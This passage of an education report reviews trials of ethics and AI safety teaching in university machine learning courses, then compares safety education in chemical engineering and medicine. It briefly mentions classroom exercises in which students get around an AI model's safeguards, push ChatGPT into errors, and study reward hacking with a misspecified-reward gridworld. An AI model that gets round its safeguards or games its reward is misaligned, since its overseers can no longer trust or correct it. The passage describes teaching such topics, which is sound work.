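Kopec and colleagues surveyed Northeastern students before and after the fall 2021 modules. Of 416 students, 189 gave paired responses that met the researchers' criteria. Students rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. The study had no comparison group, so the researchers included a statement about the past, whose score should not have changed.

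| Statement, in brief | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology design involves values at many points | 3.87 | 4.21 | +0.34 |
| Designers should consider the moral implications of each choice | 4.57 | 4.65 | +0.08 |
| Any design choice the law permits is morally permissible | 1.80 | 1.61 | −0.19 |
| Designers need experts from a range of disciplines | 4.54 | 4.61 | +0.07 |
| Check: before enrolling, I was sure I wanted to study computing | 3.63 | 3.71 | +0.08 |

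The researchers hoped for more agreement with the first, second and fourth statements and less with the third. All four scores changed as hoped, three of them by a statistically significant amount. But the check also changed, by as much as the score for the second statement and slightly more than the score for the fourth. After the researchers accounted for this, only the changes for the first and third statements remained significant.

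For three of the four statements, at least half of the students gave the best possible answer before the module, so there was little room for improvement. The first statement had the most room and showed the largest change. Its wording may have contributed to that change, because some students may not have understood the term "value laden" until the module explained it.

Students also rated how much the module had helped them, with averages of 4.13 for noticing ethical implications, 4.23 for appreciating the range of ethical concerns, 4.03 for motivation to address them and 3.88 for being able to find help. To check whether students were just trying to please, the researchers also asked whether the module had improved their programming, and the average was 2.58. This lower score suggests that students did not simply agree with everything, but they may still have rated the module generously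 on ethics because that was its subject.

Northeastern's study and Toronto's 2022 study measured students' attitudes, interest and confidence rather than their skills. Students completed assignments, but the researchers did not measure the quality of that work. Kopec and colleagues wanted to assess ethical reasoning but lacked the inexpensive graders that a doctoral program provides.

The Northeastern researchers also used their results to dispute some of Harvard's advice. Grosz and colleagues had called it crucial for computer science instructors to help design the modules and attend them. Northeastern's instructors had often done little of either, partly because of the pandemic, and the survey results were still positive. This shows that a program can shift some attitudes without close involvement from instructors. Researchers would have to compare similar modules with and without that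 involvement to find out how much it adds.

### Students' complaints and instructors' demand

In Harvard's pilot surveys, more than 80% of respondents in every course agreed that the session was interesting. But students filled in the surveys after the class, so the results probably leave out those who didn't attend.

*What's Going On With Embedded EthiCS?* (Lattman, 2023), an article in the student newspaper *The Harvard Crimson*, describes a session attended by about 50 of the nearly 200 students in a programming course. If 80% of those 50 had found the class interesting, they would have made up only about a fifth of the course. The session was optional and took place two days after a midterm, so the subject may not have been the only reason for the low turnout.

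Lattman spent 20 minutes of that session on the meaning of "responsible" and left without learning how to foresee or prevent harm. The assignment was a 400-word essay on what software engineers should do if they can foresee that a design choice will cause harm. Lattman's answer, which seemed obvious, was to avoid that choice. Naomi Bashkansky, a member of a student group called the Harvard AI Safety Team, said many students did not take the sessions seriously, partly because the lecturers underestimated them. Another student said the philosophers had a noticeable gap in their technical knowledge and remembered a machine learning session as unrelated to the course.

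Other students liked the program. One said the sessions had changed how they thought about the world, and another enjoyed learning about a real-world application because the computer science department usually focuses on theory. Lattman quotes only four students about the program, too few to show how common either view was. Simmons said the feedback had been extremely positive but measuring success would take time, because the real test is what students do once they are in industry.

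Many of the complaints concern modules that did not follow the program's own advice. Grosz and colleagues recommend an assignment that counts toward the grade, however little. *Beyond Embedding Ethics*, a *Crimson* column (Wang, 2023), quotes a student who skipped an ungraded assignment in a theory course because there was no incentive to do it. Another student wrote the essay for the programming course and said nobody graded it. By contrast, Salil Vadhan, who teaches an algorithms course, gave students a homework problem on modeling fairness mathematically and believed that they generally welcomed the session.

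Harvard's program cannot make instructors follow its advice. Kopec, who by then directed it, told Wang that the program needs instructors' help to integrate ethics more closely into a course, and that instructors have limited time. *CS 182* (Wells, 2023) describes a 2021 module in Harvard's introductory AI course that had no assignment. Grading also would not fix the complaint that the answers were obvious, because that requires harder problems.

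By November 2025 the program had more requests than it could meet. In the Harvard Gazette's *Technically, it's possible. Ethically, it's complicated*, Kopec says that the founders once struggled to persuade instructors to give up class time, but that interest soared after ChatGPT's release. For example, a language-processing course now covers companies' responsibility for chatbots, and a security course covers how to respond to hackers. For CS50, which is too large for a full-group discussion, philosophers helped write short explanations and questions for the problem sets.

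This demand comes from instructors, so it does not resolve the students' complaints. Students can still skip the ethics session even when their instructor is convinced the course needs it. The demand does show that instructors' reluctance is no longer the main limit on Harvard's program, which is now short of people to teach the modules.

### Modules on alignment and AI safety

Most of the modules these programs have published cover privacy, fairness, responsibility or the effects of technology on society. A few deal directly with what goals an AI system should pursue.

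| Module | Course | Content | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligning Reinforcement Learning Systems with Human Intent | Introductory AI, Stanford | Reward hacking, safety constraints, human feedback | Lecture |
| AI & Society | Introductory AI, Stanford | Misuse, accidents, reward hacking, overseeing AI | 70-minute lecture |
| Value Alignment | Reinforcement learning, Stanford | Whether to follow users' intentions, preferences or interests, or morality | Two 45-minute lectures |
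| Reward functions | Reinforcement learning, Harvard | Which groups a reward benefits | Class and problem-set question |
| Recommender System Objectives | Machine learning, Toronto | Whether to maximize users' preferences or another target | Two-hour class |

The first of these lectures is the most technical. Deng and Rivera adapted some of it from a 2023 tutorial by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at UC Berkeley. They discussed why it is risky to let an agent learn by trial and error in the real world, and whether companies fairly pay the people who rate AI outputs.

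The Toronto module is the only one on the University of Toronto's *Modules* list that is clearly about an AI system's objective, and no title on the list mentions alignment or safety. Students consider whether a service such as Netflix should give people what they prefer or pursue something else, such as varied content or well-being. This question does not require them to study how a system might exploit the objective they choose.

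Other modules teach safety without using the word. One Stanford assignment is about classifiers that flag toxic comments. Because toxic comments often attack particular groups, a classifier can learn to treat any mention of those groups as a sign of toxicity. This is a shortcut, like the chest drains in the X-ray data. Students learn about maximum group loss, the loss of whichever group the model serves worst:

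L_max(θ) = max over groups g of L_g(θ)

Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.1 on 95% of comments and 1.0 on the 5% that mention a certain group, for an overall average of 0.145. A second model has losses of 0.2 and 0.3, for an overall average of 0.205. Ordinary training would select the first model because its average is lower. A developer who minimizes the maximum group loss would choose the second, since its worst loss is 0.3 instead of 1.0. The assignment is about fairness, but the same calculation can help a developer detect a model that fails on an unusual type of input.

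At Harvard, a recent module in a course on planning and learning used a 2023 accident in San Francisco. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a self-driving car, which dragged her 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Pulling over is normally a sensible response to a collision, but here it caused harm. Michael Pope, a philosophy postdoc, had students discuss how to design and train systems for situations that nobody predicted.

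### What a safety program could copy

A program for safety content could use Harvard's basic procedure, in which an expert and the instructor choose a topic that fits the course and plan a session and a graded assignment. The instructor knows what students have just learned, and the expert does most of the new work. This would suit an instructor who has a class session to spare but no time to learn the research on reward hacking.

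The expert would often need different training from a philosopher's. Philosophers are well placed to teach questions such as which preferences a system should follow or who should bear the risk of its mistakes. They are less likely to know why adversarial training lowers accuracy or how a reward model fails. If some students found the philosophers' technical knowledge too thin for a session on ethics, the problem would be worse in a session on robustness. A doctoral student who works on AI safety could teach that session, and a philosopher could join for topics such as value alignment, where much of the difficulty is philosophical.

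Discussion would also have to take less of the time in a safety session. In the two classes of Northeastern's AI module, lectures took about 45 of the 200 minutes, and group tasks and discussion took the rest. That division makes sense when students have to weigh competing interests, but they can talk about reward hacking for an hour without learning to find a case of it. They could instead spend that hour training an agent on a faulty reward, or testing a classifier on data from a second hospital, and discuss the results afterward. Stanford's flood assignment and Vadhan's fairness problem already combine a calculation with a judgment.

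Technical tasks would also make it easier to test what students learn. Grosz and colleagues found that students who were used to problems with one correct answer struggled when several answers were acceptable. Safety includes both kinds of problem. An instructor could give students an X-ray classifier that relies on chest drains and have them find out why it fails on newly arrived patients. Half of the course's sections could do this before the module and half after it. If more of the students who had taken the module found the shortcut, that would be evidence that they had learned a skill. Toronto's confidence scores and Northeastern's ratings don't provide such evidence.

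## Trials of ethics and policy modules in single machine learning courses

An instructor can add ethics or safety content to one course without a department-wide program, and a few have published results, mostly from small pilots of ethics or policy material. Students generally liked the material, and some reported more confidence, but their attitudes to AI changed little. In a Colorado trial that scored written answers, students' reasoning became slightly more detailed. No published trial appears to have tested whether students in a core course became better at finding or preventing safety failures.

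### Two policy lectures at Virginia Tech

*Educating a Responsible AI Workforce* (Weichert and Eldardiry, 2025) describes a module in an introductory graduate machine learning course in fall 2024. The course had 40 students, about three-quarters of them in computer science. The module's two 75-minute lectures replaced the course's single lecture on ethics. Weichert, the teaching assistant, taught them after the final exam and just after the Thanksgiving break. The module had no assignment.

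The first lecture covered avoiding harm, privacy and trustworthiness. One example was a game in which people try to evade an AI pedestrian detector while crossing a street, a physical form of adversarial attack. Students also tried to get ChatGPT to give made-up answers or malfunction.

The second lecture covered regulation and included a game called *Congress vs. Evil Inc.* Some students led a technology company, some were members of Congress, and the rest were voters. In each round the company handed out a limited number of bribe cards. A member whose bribe exceeded a threshold had to vote against the proposed rule, and the voters could then remove one member. Some students pointed out that the voters had no clear motives, so few members lost their seats.

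Students filled in anonymous surveys at the start of the first lecture and the end of the second. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Students who agreed that they | Before (17 responses) | After (13 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Can discuss AI regulation with peers | 7 (41%) | 8 (62%) |
| Feel confident implementing AI policies at work | 10 (59%) | 9 (69%) |
| Are interested in a career in AI policy | 3 (18%) | 5 (38%) |

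The share of students confident about implementing policies rose only because fewer people answered the second survey. The apparent doubling of interest in policy careers amounts to a difference of two students, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. Because the surveys were anonymous, the researchers could not check whether anyone had changed their mind. Students with little interest in policy may have skipped the second lecture or the second survey.

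Most attitudes to AI ethics and policy stayed the same. Weichert and Eldardiry suggest that this is because students form these attitudes mainly by using AI tools, rather than because of a flaw in the module. But the survey could easily have missed a real change. With 17 and 13 responses, it could reliably detect only a shift of about one standard deviation, which is larger than the difference of 0.6 found in Toronto's controlled study.

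Only 20 to 30 students attended each lecture. Weichert and Eldardiry attribute the low turnout to the timing and the lack of any grade or attendance check, and recommend adding an assignment. They also acknowledge that the module had little connection to the course's technical content. For example, the lectures covered hallucination, in which a language model states something false, but not how to prevent it.

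Weichert, Dunlap and colleagues describe a longer version, with three lectures and an assignment, in *The AI Policy Module* (2025). They taught it in a graduate course on computing ethics, so it no longer tested whether the material fits a technical course. But the assignment was closer to safety. Groups of two or three students either got around the safeguards of an existing model or tuned a model to follow an ethical principle of their choice. Graders checked only that each group had completed the work.

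This time 44 students answered the first survey and 30 the second, and responses to 6 of the 14 statements changed significantly. Students became more worried about AI's ethical impact and more confident about discussing regulation. The evidence is weaker than the significance test implies, because the researchers compared each later response with the average from the first survey as if that average were exact. Allowing for its uncertainty would widen the margin of error by roughly 30%.

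### Ethics throughout a Colorado course

In spring 2024, Jayapal, Hammerman and Chaspari spread ethics through a whole graduate machine learning course at the University of Colorado Boulder, which had one section in person and one online. They sent a survey to 86 students (*Expanding AI Ethics in Higher Education Technical Curricula*, 2025).

The course had a lecture on explaining a model's outputs and another on fairness, but much of the new material was in the homework. Students predicted breast cancer survival and discussed whether the model would work in real hospitals and for different groups of patients. They also used recordings of job interviews to predict how employable people seemed. For the final project, teams built a model that detects depression from speech, checked whether it leaked private information, and tried methods for reducing bias. Jayapal and colleagues do not say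 what they removed to make room. Questions about a model that students are already building take less class time than a separate module, though they add to the homework.

Students rated 28 statements about ethical AI and wrote answers to three case studies in the first week and again in the last. They received bonus points for taking part. The researchers scored how deeply each answer discussed an issue, from 0 for no mention to 3 for an analysis of trade-offs. A student who wrote only that privacy was a concern would score 1.

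Students' ratings of the 28 statements did not change significantly. Their average rating for the statements about considering ethics throughout a system's life started at 2.49 on a scale from −3 to 3, which left little room for an increase. But the average depth of their written answers rose from 1.40 to 1.60, though they raised about the same number of issues. Among the 33 students who answered both surveys, the average gain was 0.285 points, with an uncertainty range of about 0.06 to 0.51.

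One case study was about distribution shift, though the researchers did not use the term. It describes a model that estimates lung damage from COVID-19. The model was trained on X-rays from one private hospital, but radiologists in many other settings will use it. A student who understood distribution shift would ask how the model performs on other hospitals' patients and scanners.

The results do not show how many students asked this. Jayapal and colleagues counted concerns about unrepresentative training data under fairness, which they dropped from the analysis because the scorers agreed on its depth only about half the time. The reported gain therefore leaves out one of the course's main ethics topics, along with some of the answers most relevant to safety.

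Students also rated how helpful the ethics activities were, giving an average of 2.41 out of 3. The scale ran from "neutral" to "strongly helped", with no negative option.

### Ethics questions for student projects

*Integrating Ethics within Machine-Learning Courses* (2019), whose syllabus count is widely cited, also reports a trial of ten ethical questions, drawn from a literature review, that anyone running a machine learning project should consider. In the pilot, 85 students used the questions in their own projects. The researchers concluded that the list helped students identify and explain the main ethical issues.

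This method takes almost no class time, and the same list works for any project. But students may raise an issue only because it is on the list. An instructor would have to give them a new project without the list to find out whether they had learned to notice such issues themselves. Explaining an issue in a report also doesn't show that students changed their model because of it.

The authors also wrote three modules that put ethical questions into ordinary machine learning assignments, such as one on linear regression. They designed the modules not to displace core content.

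Other instructors have tried single sessions. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *How might data science students consider ethics* describes a pilot in a machine learning class at Santa Clara University's business school. Georgetown Ethics Lab's *Probing the Biases and Ethics of Machine Learning* describes a workshop on bias that a visiting philosopher and the instructor of a Vanderbilt course designed, with Amazon's biased hiring software as a case study. In February 2026, William Rebelsky of Grinnell College presented *Impacts of Adding Ethics Modules to Individual Computing Courses* at SIGCSE, a computing education conference. That study covers computing courses in general, so it is only indirectly relevant to machine learning.

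### A Wellesley elective built around ethics

Ethics played a larger part in a fall 2024 elective at Wellesley College, a small liberal arts college. *Teaching Probabilistic Machine Learning in the Liberal Arts* (Yacoby, 2026) describes the course, which Yacoby designed for advanced undergraduates with little experience of machine learning. It had 16 students and required only single-variable calculus and some programming.

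Yacoby's course at Wellesley made room by cutting derivations of the formulas that fit a model to data, which usually take up much of the time in courses on this subject. Software did the fitting, and students concentrated on what each model assumes and what happens when the assumption is wrong. Most examples came from an invented "Intergalactic Hypothetical Hospital", but each new technique also came with a real case that called its value into question.

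In one class, students examined how ordinary regression favors the majority because it minimizes average error. Suppose 90% of patients recover in 10 days and 10% in 20 days, and nothing in the data shows which group a patient belongs to. The single prediction with the lowest average squared error is 11 days, which is off by one day for most patients and nine days for the rest. Students added a hidden variable to the model and assessed whether this solved the problem. In this example, the new model could give a 90% chance of about 10 days and a 10% chance of about 20. Doctors would then know about the second group, though they still couldn't tell which patients were in it.

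This is technical safety content as well as ethics, because students find a failure caused by the objective and test a remedy. But Yacoby evaluated the course with an anonymous opinion survey, which 12 of the 16 students answered. All 12 said they enjoyed the course and felt better prepared to join public conversations about AI. Most of the other statements got agreement from 11 or 12 students.

All 12 students said the mathematics helped them understand the ethics, but only 9 said the ethics helped them understand the mathematics. These answers give weaker support for the claim that ethics improves technical learning than the other percentages suggest.

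The students had chosen the course, and every published statement was worded in its favor, so students inclined to agree with statements would have made the course look better. Northeastern's researchers guarded against this by including statements on which the modules should not have changed students' answers. The class was also small enough for the four missing responses to matter. If all four students disagreed with a statement that 11 others supported, agreement would fall from 92% to 69%.

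Yacoby notes that the evaluation had no control group or long-term follow-up. The course may also be hard to copy, because it relied on close discussion in a small class and many instructors feel unqualified to teach ethics.

### Why the results are hard to interpret

The Virginia Tech, Colorado and Wellesley trials had no comparison group. This matters most at Colorado, where the essays provide the best evidence of learning. By the end of the semester, students had taken a full machine learning course, and the 33 who answered both surveys were seeing the same three questions for the second time. Either the course or the repetition could have deepened their answers without any ethics teaching. Jayapal and colleagues also could not tell whether students had used AI to write their answers.

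In each of these trials, the people who developed the material also evaluated it. At Colorado, one researcher scored every essay, and two others checked 15% of them. The paper mentions no attempt to hide which essays came from the end of the course. A scorer who expected improvement might have scored the later ones slightly higher, which matters because the average gain was only 0.2 points. Shuffling the essays and removing the dates would have been an easy way to avoid this problem.

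*Ethics vs. Abstraction* (2024) describes a laboratory study with a better design than the course trials. The researcher randomly assigned 85 students to two versions of a lesson on k-means clustering, a method that sorts data into groups of similar items. One version taught the method through a story with an ethical problem, and the other used only abstract numbers. The researcher tested technical knowledge and the ability to spot ethical issues. The course trials did not measure whether ethics content harms technical learning, an obvious worry for instructors, but this design can show whether it does.

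Researchers can also compare students without assigning them at random. *Psychological Measurement Of Technology Ethics Education Using The REGAIN Empirical Framework* reports that students who had completed a technology ethics course were more aware of potential harms than a control group. The researchers say they cannot show that the course caused the difference. Students who care about such harms may be more likely to take an ethics course.

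The published trials may also have had better results than a typical attempt, because instructors whose module went badly have less reason to write a paper about it.

### Trials of safety content

Trials of modules on robustness, misspecified objectives or alignment are very rare. The nearest example in a core course is Pisan's introductory AI course at Bothell, where students wrote about a paperclip-maximizing AI. *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* reports attendance but not what students learned. The three later ethics exercises drew 44, 39 and 36 of the 46 students, so attendance was at least 78%, compared with 50% to 75% at Virginia Tech. Pisan's exercises counted toward the grade, which probably raised attendance, though the two courses differed in many other ways.

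The course also shows how planned content can be cut. Students were supposed to build a language model from scratch in weeks 5 to 8 so that they would understand the tools they were using, but class time ran short and Pisan used those hours for the team projects instead. A safety module planned for the second half of a course would face the same risk.

Researchers have tested a teaching tool for adversarial examples, but not a course module. In *Panda or not Panda?* (2023), ten people took a quiz, spent about 16 minutes with an interactive program that shows how attacks work, and took a second quiz. They averaged 91% on the second quiz, significantly better than on the first. They also did well on ten new questions, so they had not just remembered the earlier ones. The quizzes tested knowledge rather than opinion, but the study had no comparison group. Because the second quiz came immediately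 after the program, the study also doesn't show what people would remember at the end of a course.

Instructors can also find lesson plans that nobody has tested on students. *UKP-SQuARE* (2023) proposes a class in which students attack a program that answers questions about a text. In one example, replacing a full stop with the word "wore" changes the program's answer.

*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) includes a ten-minute exercise on misspecified rewards within a 50-minute lesson. Students train an agent on a five-by-five grid, where it gains 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for falling into a pit and loses 0.1 for each ordinary step. They then change the pit reward to +5. The agent starts heading for the pits, which looks like a clear case of a faulty reward.

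The goal is still the better choice. With the tool's discount factor of 0.95, going to the goal is worth 6.4 points from the start and going to the nearest pit is worth 4.0. The agent picks the pit because it is closer and the agent found it first, so the remedy is more exploration. If students raise the pit reward to 20, the pit is worth 16.9 and entering it is the best policy. Above a pit reward of about 7.8, the pit is the better choice, so more exploration only makes the agent more certain to choose it, and the designer has to fix the reward.

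Jueng checked that the program learns correctly but deliberately postponed testing it with students. In simulations, the agent's preferred action was optimal in 98.5% of grid squares on average. This shows that the lesson is accurate, but students may still find it confusing.

The ethics trials suggest that an ungraded safety module held after the final exam will lose many students, and that one or two lectures are unlikely to change what students believe about AI. The Colorado results suggest that homework and projects may improve the detail of students' reasoning. But a student who writes well about fairness may still be unable to tell a faulty reward from poor exploration, and none of the ethics trials tested a similar skill.

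Jueng's exercise would be a good test of that skill. An instructor could show students two agents that dive into pits, along with the rewards and the grid, and ask which agent needs a different reward. Half the class, chosen at random, would take the test before the lesson, and the other half would take it after. If half of the untaught students and three-quarters of the taught students answered correctly, a trial with about 58 students in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large introductory course could run the trial in a week.

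## How chemical engineering and medicine built safety into their degrees

Chemical engineering and medicine both added safety teaching to degrees that were already full. In US chemical engineering, a fatal explosion in 2007 led to a change in the accreditation rules, and the share of departments that require a safety course has roughly doubled. Medicine had a far larger death toll and a free curriculum from the World Health Organization. The evidence that medical students learned the material is much stronger than the evidence that patients benefited. Machine learning has teaching materials too, but few independent investigations of accidents and little outside pressure on departments.

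### The explosion at T2 Laboratories

T2 Laboratories was a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, that made a gasoline additive. A chemical engineer and a chemist had founded it to blend solvents, and neither had worked with reactive chemical processes before. The first step in making the additive gave off heat. Such a reaction speeds up as it gets hotter, so if cooling doesn't remove the heat fast enough, the temperature climbs faster and faster in what engineers call a runaway reaction.

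The Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) describes how the company missed the danger. The chemist ran about 110 test batches in a one-liter reactor but never took them above 380°F. The reaction that destroyed the plant starts above 390°F, when the sodium in the mixture begins to react with the solvent and releases far more heat.

The test reactor also needed no cooling, which was misleading because a reaction produces heat throughout the liquid, but the heat leaves through the walls. T2's production reactor held 2,450 gallons, about 9,300 times as much as the test reactor. If both had the same shape, the production reactor would be 21 times as wide and have 1/21 as much wall area per liter.

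T2 had other warnings. Three of the first ten production batches heated up unexpectedly, and one of them became a runaway reaction. The company changed the recipe and continued production, then made the batches a third larger in 2005 with no recorded analysis of the risk. A consultant had advised a hazard and operability study, in which engineers work out the causes and consequences of possible faults, such as too little cooling water. The board found no evidence that T2 did one.

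On December 19, 2007, during the 175th batch, the temperature kept rising after the operator should have started the cooling. The cooling system had no backup, and T2 repaired its parts only after they failed. At 1:23 pm the operator had a colleague call the owners for help. Ten minutes later the reactor burst with the force of 1,400 pounds of TNT. The explosion killed the operator, two other employees and the owner who was a chemical engineer. It injured 32 people, 28 of them at neighboring businesses.

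The investigators could not tell which part of the cooling system had failed, but they ruled out the other explanations, such as contamination. They also had a laboratory run T2's recipe without enough cooling, and the reaction burst the test containers.

### From the explosion to the accreditation rules

The Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, concluded that the root cause was T2's failure to recognize the hazard. Part of its report dealt with the owners' education. The chemical engineer among them had a bachelor's degree in the subject and served on his university's curriculum advisory board. But most chemical engineering degrees did not specifically teach students to recognize reactive hazards, and the accreditation rules did not require it.

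The evidence that poor education contributed to the accident is weaker than the evidence that inadequate cooling did. T2's owners had already seen a batch run away and had been told to study the hazards, so they might have ignored university teaching on the subject too. But their knowledge mattered more than it would have at a larger plant, because the main federal rules on process safety did not cover the chemicals they were using. Nobody outside the company was required to check the design for the risk of a runaway reaction.

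The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) asked the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) to work with ABET, which accredits engineering and computing degrees, to add reactive hazards to the accreditation requirements. The board could not require either organization to act. According to *CSB Applauds AIChE's Response to Including Reactive Hazard Awareness* (2012), AIChE proposed a broader rule covering all process hazards, and ABET approved it in October 2011.

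ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Engineering Programs* (2025) requires chemical engineering degrees to teach students to use science when they design, analyze and control processes, and a single clause adds that this teaching must cover "the hazards associated with these processes". ABET's *Proposed Changes to the Criteria* (2025), which would apply to reviews from 2027–28, keeps the clause. The criteria list subjects rather than courses, so a department can create a safety course, spread the material across existing ones, or do both. They set no minimum number of hours.

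### Teaching materials came first

Faculty had good teaching materials long before the explosion. AIChE founded its Center for Chemical Process Safety in 1985, the year after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1990 the center published a book of safety homework problems for courses throughout the degree and gave copies to students and faculty. Daniel Crowl and Joseph Louvar published the first undergraduate textbook on process safety at about the same time.

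In 1992 the center set up a program called Safety and Chemical Engineering Education, or SAChE. It began with 37 member universities, grew to more than 100, and produced 70 teaching modules, including case histories. Faculty could also attend workshops with plant tours and talks by industry experts. SAChE added a student certificate in 2008 and issued about 800 of them in the first year.

Yet in 2006, 14 years after SAChE began, only about a fifth of the departments that answered a survey required a process safety course. Free materials help instructors who already want to teach the subject but give departments little reason to make room for it in the curriculum.

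### A heat balance that becomes a runaway

Fogler and Hirshfield (2021) explain that chemical engineering degrees have almost no room for another course, so the University of Michigan wrote safety modules for the core courses instead. The university's *Safety Module 2a* (2021), for a course on reactor design, is about a 1969 explosion at a Monsanto plant in Illinois.

Students in this course already learn to compare the heat that a reaction generates, Q_g, with the heat that the cooling removes, Q_r. The temperature T changes at the rate

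dT/dt = (Q_g − Q_r) / C

where C is the heat needed to warm the whole mixture by one degree. The cooling can remove at most

Q_r = UA(T − Tₐ)

Here Tₐ is the temperature of the cooling water, and UA measures how easily heat passes into it. At Monsanto, UA was 35.85 kilocalories per minute for each degree, and the water was at 25°C. At the normal operating temperature of 175°C, the water could remove up to 35.85 × 150, or about 5,400 kilocalories per minute.

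The plant's cooling had failed briefly many times without harm. Then managers nearly tripled the amount of the main reactant. The cooling failed 45 minutes into the batch and came back ten minutes later, but the reactor exploded around midnight. The table compares the two recipes. Its remaining quantities come from the textbook example the module is based on.

| | Original recipe | Nearly tripled |
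|---|---|---|
| Heat generated when the cooling failed, at 175°C (kcal/min) | 2,700 | 3,900 |
| Temperature ten minutes later | 189°C | 195°C |
| Heat generated at that temperature (kcal/min) | 3,900 | 6,600 |
| Most the cooling could then remove (kcal/min) | 5,900 | 6,100 |

With the original recipe, the cooling could still have removed more heat than the reaction produced and brought the temperature back down, but the larger batch produced more heat than the cooling could remove. Each further degree increased the heat generated more than the heat removed, so the gap kept growing. By the same calculation, restoring the cooling within about eight minutes would have prevented the explosion.

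Students use a simulation to show that the larger batch would have been safe if the cooling had not failed, and that the cooling failure would have been harmless with the original recipe. They then plot the longest safe interruption in cooling against the time it begins. This is an ordinary reactor design problem, but students also learn how a routine fault led to an explosion after the recipe changed.

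Willey, Cutlip and Fogler (2021) do the same with T2 in *Safety Module 1*. Students set UA to zero to simulate the failed cooling, then find the lowest UA that keeps the solvent from decomposing. They can also estimate how often an accident should occur by multiplying the frequency of the initial fault by the chance that each safeguard fails. If the cooling fails once in ten years and a rupture disk, which bursts to release pressure, fails one time in 100, the estimate is one explosion in 1,000 years.

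At T2 that estimate would have been badly wrong. The company had set its disk to burst at 400 pounds per square inch, and investigators found that no disk with that setting was likely to save the reactor once the solvent began to react. The chance that the safeguard would fail was close to 1, so the estimate should have been about one explosion in ten years. A disk set at 75 pounds would probably have released the pressure in time.

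### What changed in chemical engineering departments

In *The 2023 Timepoint in the Development of Process Safety Education*, Ford, Dahm and colleagues (2025) compared their survey of US and Canadian departments with three earlier ones.

| Survey | Departments that replied | Required a safety course | Taught safety throughout the degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 102 | 21% | Not asked |
| 2012 | 106 | 27% | Not asked |
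| 2014 | 81 | 37% | More than 37% |
| 2023 | 95 | 44% | 68% |

(The Chemical Safety Board gave the 2006 figure as 11%, apparently because it counted all 180 departments that were sent the survey, including those that did not reply.)

In 2023, 22% of chemical engineering departments both required a safety course and taught safety throughout the degree, while another 46% taught it throughout the degree without requiring a course. Safety was most common in the later courses, including reactor design, process control, laboratories and the final design project. *Integrating Process Safety across the Curriculum* describes one department that built safety into eight core courses.

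The change was especially large for reactivity hazards, the subject that T2's owners had lacked. In 2010, 25% of departments covered these hazards in their course on reaction rates and reactors, and by 2020, 68% of these courses did. However, 74% of departments in the 2010 survey said the course covered "safety and runaway reactions", so many students had probably heard of runaways before the rule changed.

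Chance is unlikely to explain the rise from 21% to 44%, but the respondents may not be typical. More than half of the 2023 respondents taught process safety themselves, and departments with no such instructor may have ignored the survey. Accreditation is also not the only possible cause of the rise. The explosion received wide publicity, the Chemical Safety Board made a video about it, and 89% of departments with a required course were using the board's videos by 2023.

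The surveys also recorded what departments taught rather than what students learned. On average, departments without a required course expected less of their students than departments with one. SAChE had 36 online courses by 2022, but 37% of departments required none of them. Nobody appears to have tested whether graduates who studied under the new rule are better at recognizing a runaway reaction.

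When Ford and colleagues asked what made process safety hard to teach, 24 respondents from departments with no required course said it was hard to fit into the curriculum. One said the department was already being asked to cut about 15 credits. Others had trouble finding someone to teach it. Many faculty have never worked in industry, and one respondent wrote that most "are not eager to teach such a course". Crowl, who co-wrote both the 1990 textbook and the survey, said the complaints about staffing had not changed since 1990. The departments that added safety therefore did so without solving these problems.

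### Medicine after *To Err Is Human*

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, published *To Err Is Human*. It estimated that medical errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 people a year in US hospitals. The higher figure came from a study of hospital records in New York. In that study, medical care had injured 3.7% of patients, 13.6% of those injuries had led to death, and 58% of the injuries were preventable:

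33.6 million admissions × 3.7% × 13.6% × 58% ≈ 98,000 deaths

Other researchers disputed how many of these deaths were preventable. Hayward and Hofer (2001), in *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors*, had doctors review 111 deaths at veterans' hospitals. The doctors rated 23% as at least possibly preventable, but only 6% as probably or definitely so. Many of the patients were already very ill. The doctors estimated that with the best care, only 0.5% of those who died would have lived at least three more months in good cognitive health.

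The report's main argument, that most errors come from badly designed systems rather than careless individuals, does not depend on the exact number. For example, a nurse is more likely to give the wrong drug if two drugs come in similar packages. The report recommended that professional societies develop a patient safety curriculum and encourage its adoption in training and certification.

Medical schools were slow to respond. Seven years after the report, *Patient Safety Education at U.S. and Canadian Medical Schools* (Alper and colleagues, 2006) found that only about a quarter of the schools that replied to its survey had an explicit patient safety curriculum. A similar share of chemical engineering departments required a safety course that year.

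The World Health Organization published a curriculum guide for medical schools in 2009 and an edition for dentistry, medicine, midwifery, nursing and pharmacy in 2011. Both are free and cover 11 topics, including teamwork, learning from errors, infection control and the safe use of medicines. They include teaching materials and suggestions for fitting each topic into existing courses, such as teaching infection control with microbiology. Repeated surveys like those in chemical engineering are harder to find, so it is less clear how far safety teaching has spread since then.

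### What the medical evaluations found

Medicine has evaluated its safety teaching far more thoroughly than chemical engineering has. *Teaching Quality Improvement and Patient Safety to Trainees* (Wong et al., 2010) reviewed 41 curricula for medical students and junior doctors. Participants generally liked the teaching, and most of the curricula improved their knowledge. Thirteen (32%) changed how care was delivered locally, and seven (17%) significantly improved the part of care they targeted. *The Outcomes of Recent Patient Safety Education Interventions for Trainee Physicians and Medical Students* (Kirkman et al., 2015) reviewed 26 later studies and found a similar pattern, with little evidence about benefits to patients.

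A student may not make independent treatment decisions for years, and by then many other things have affected how safely they work, so the lack of evidence about patients does not show that the teaching failed. But better test scores are weak evidence of safer behavior. *Changing and Sustaining Medical Students' Knowledge, Skills, and Attitudes about Patient Safety and Medical Fallibility* (Madigosky et al., 2006) followed students at the University of Missouri for a year after a safety course. By then, 76% said they had seen an error. Of those, 46% had told a faculty member about one, and only 7% had used the hospital's reporting system.

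### Wards that teach the opposite

Medical students learn much of their behavior by watching senior staff on the wards, which educators call the hidden curriculum. Students told in a lecture to report every error are less likely to do so if they have seen a senior doctor blame someone who reported one. Wong and colleagues found that participants in some courses noticed such conflicts between teaching and local practice.

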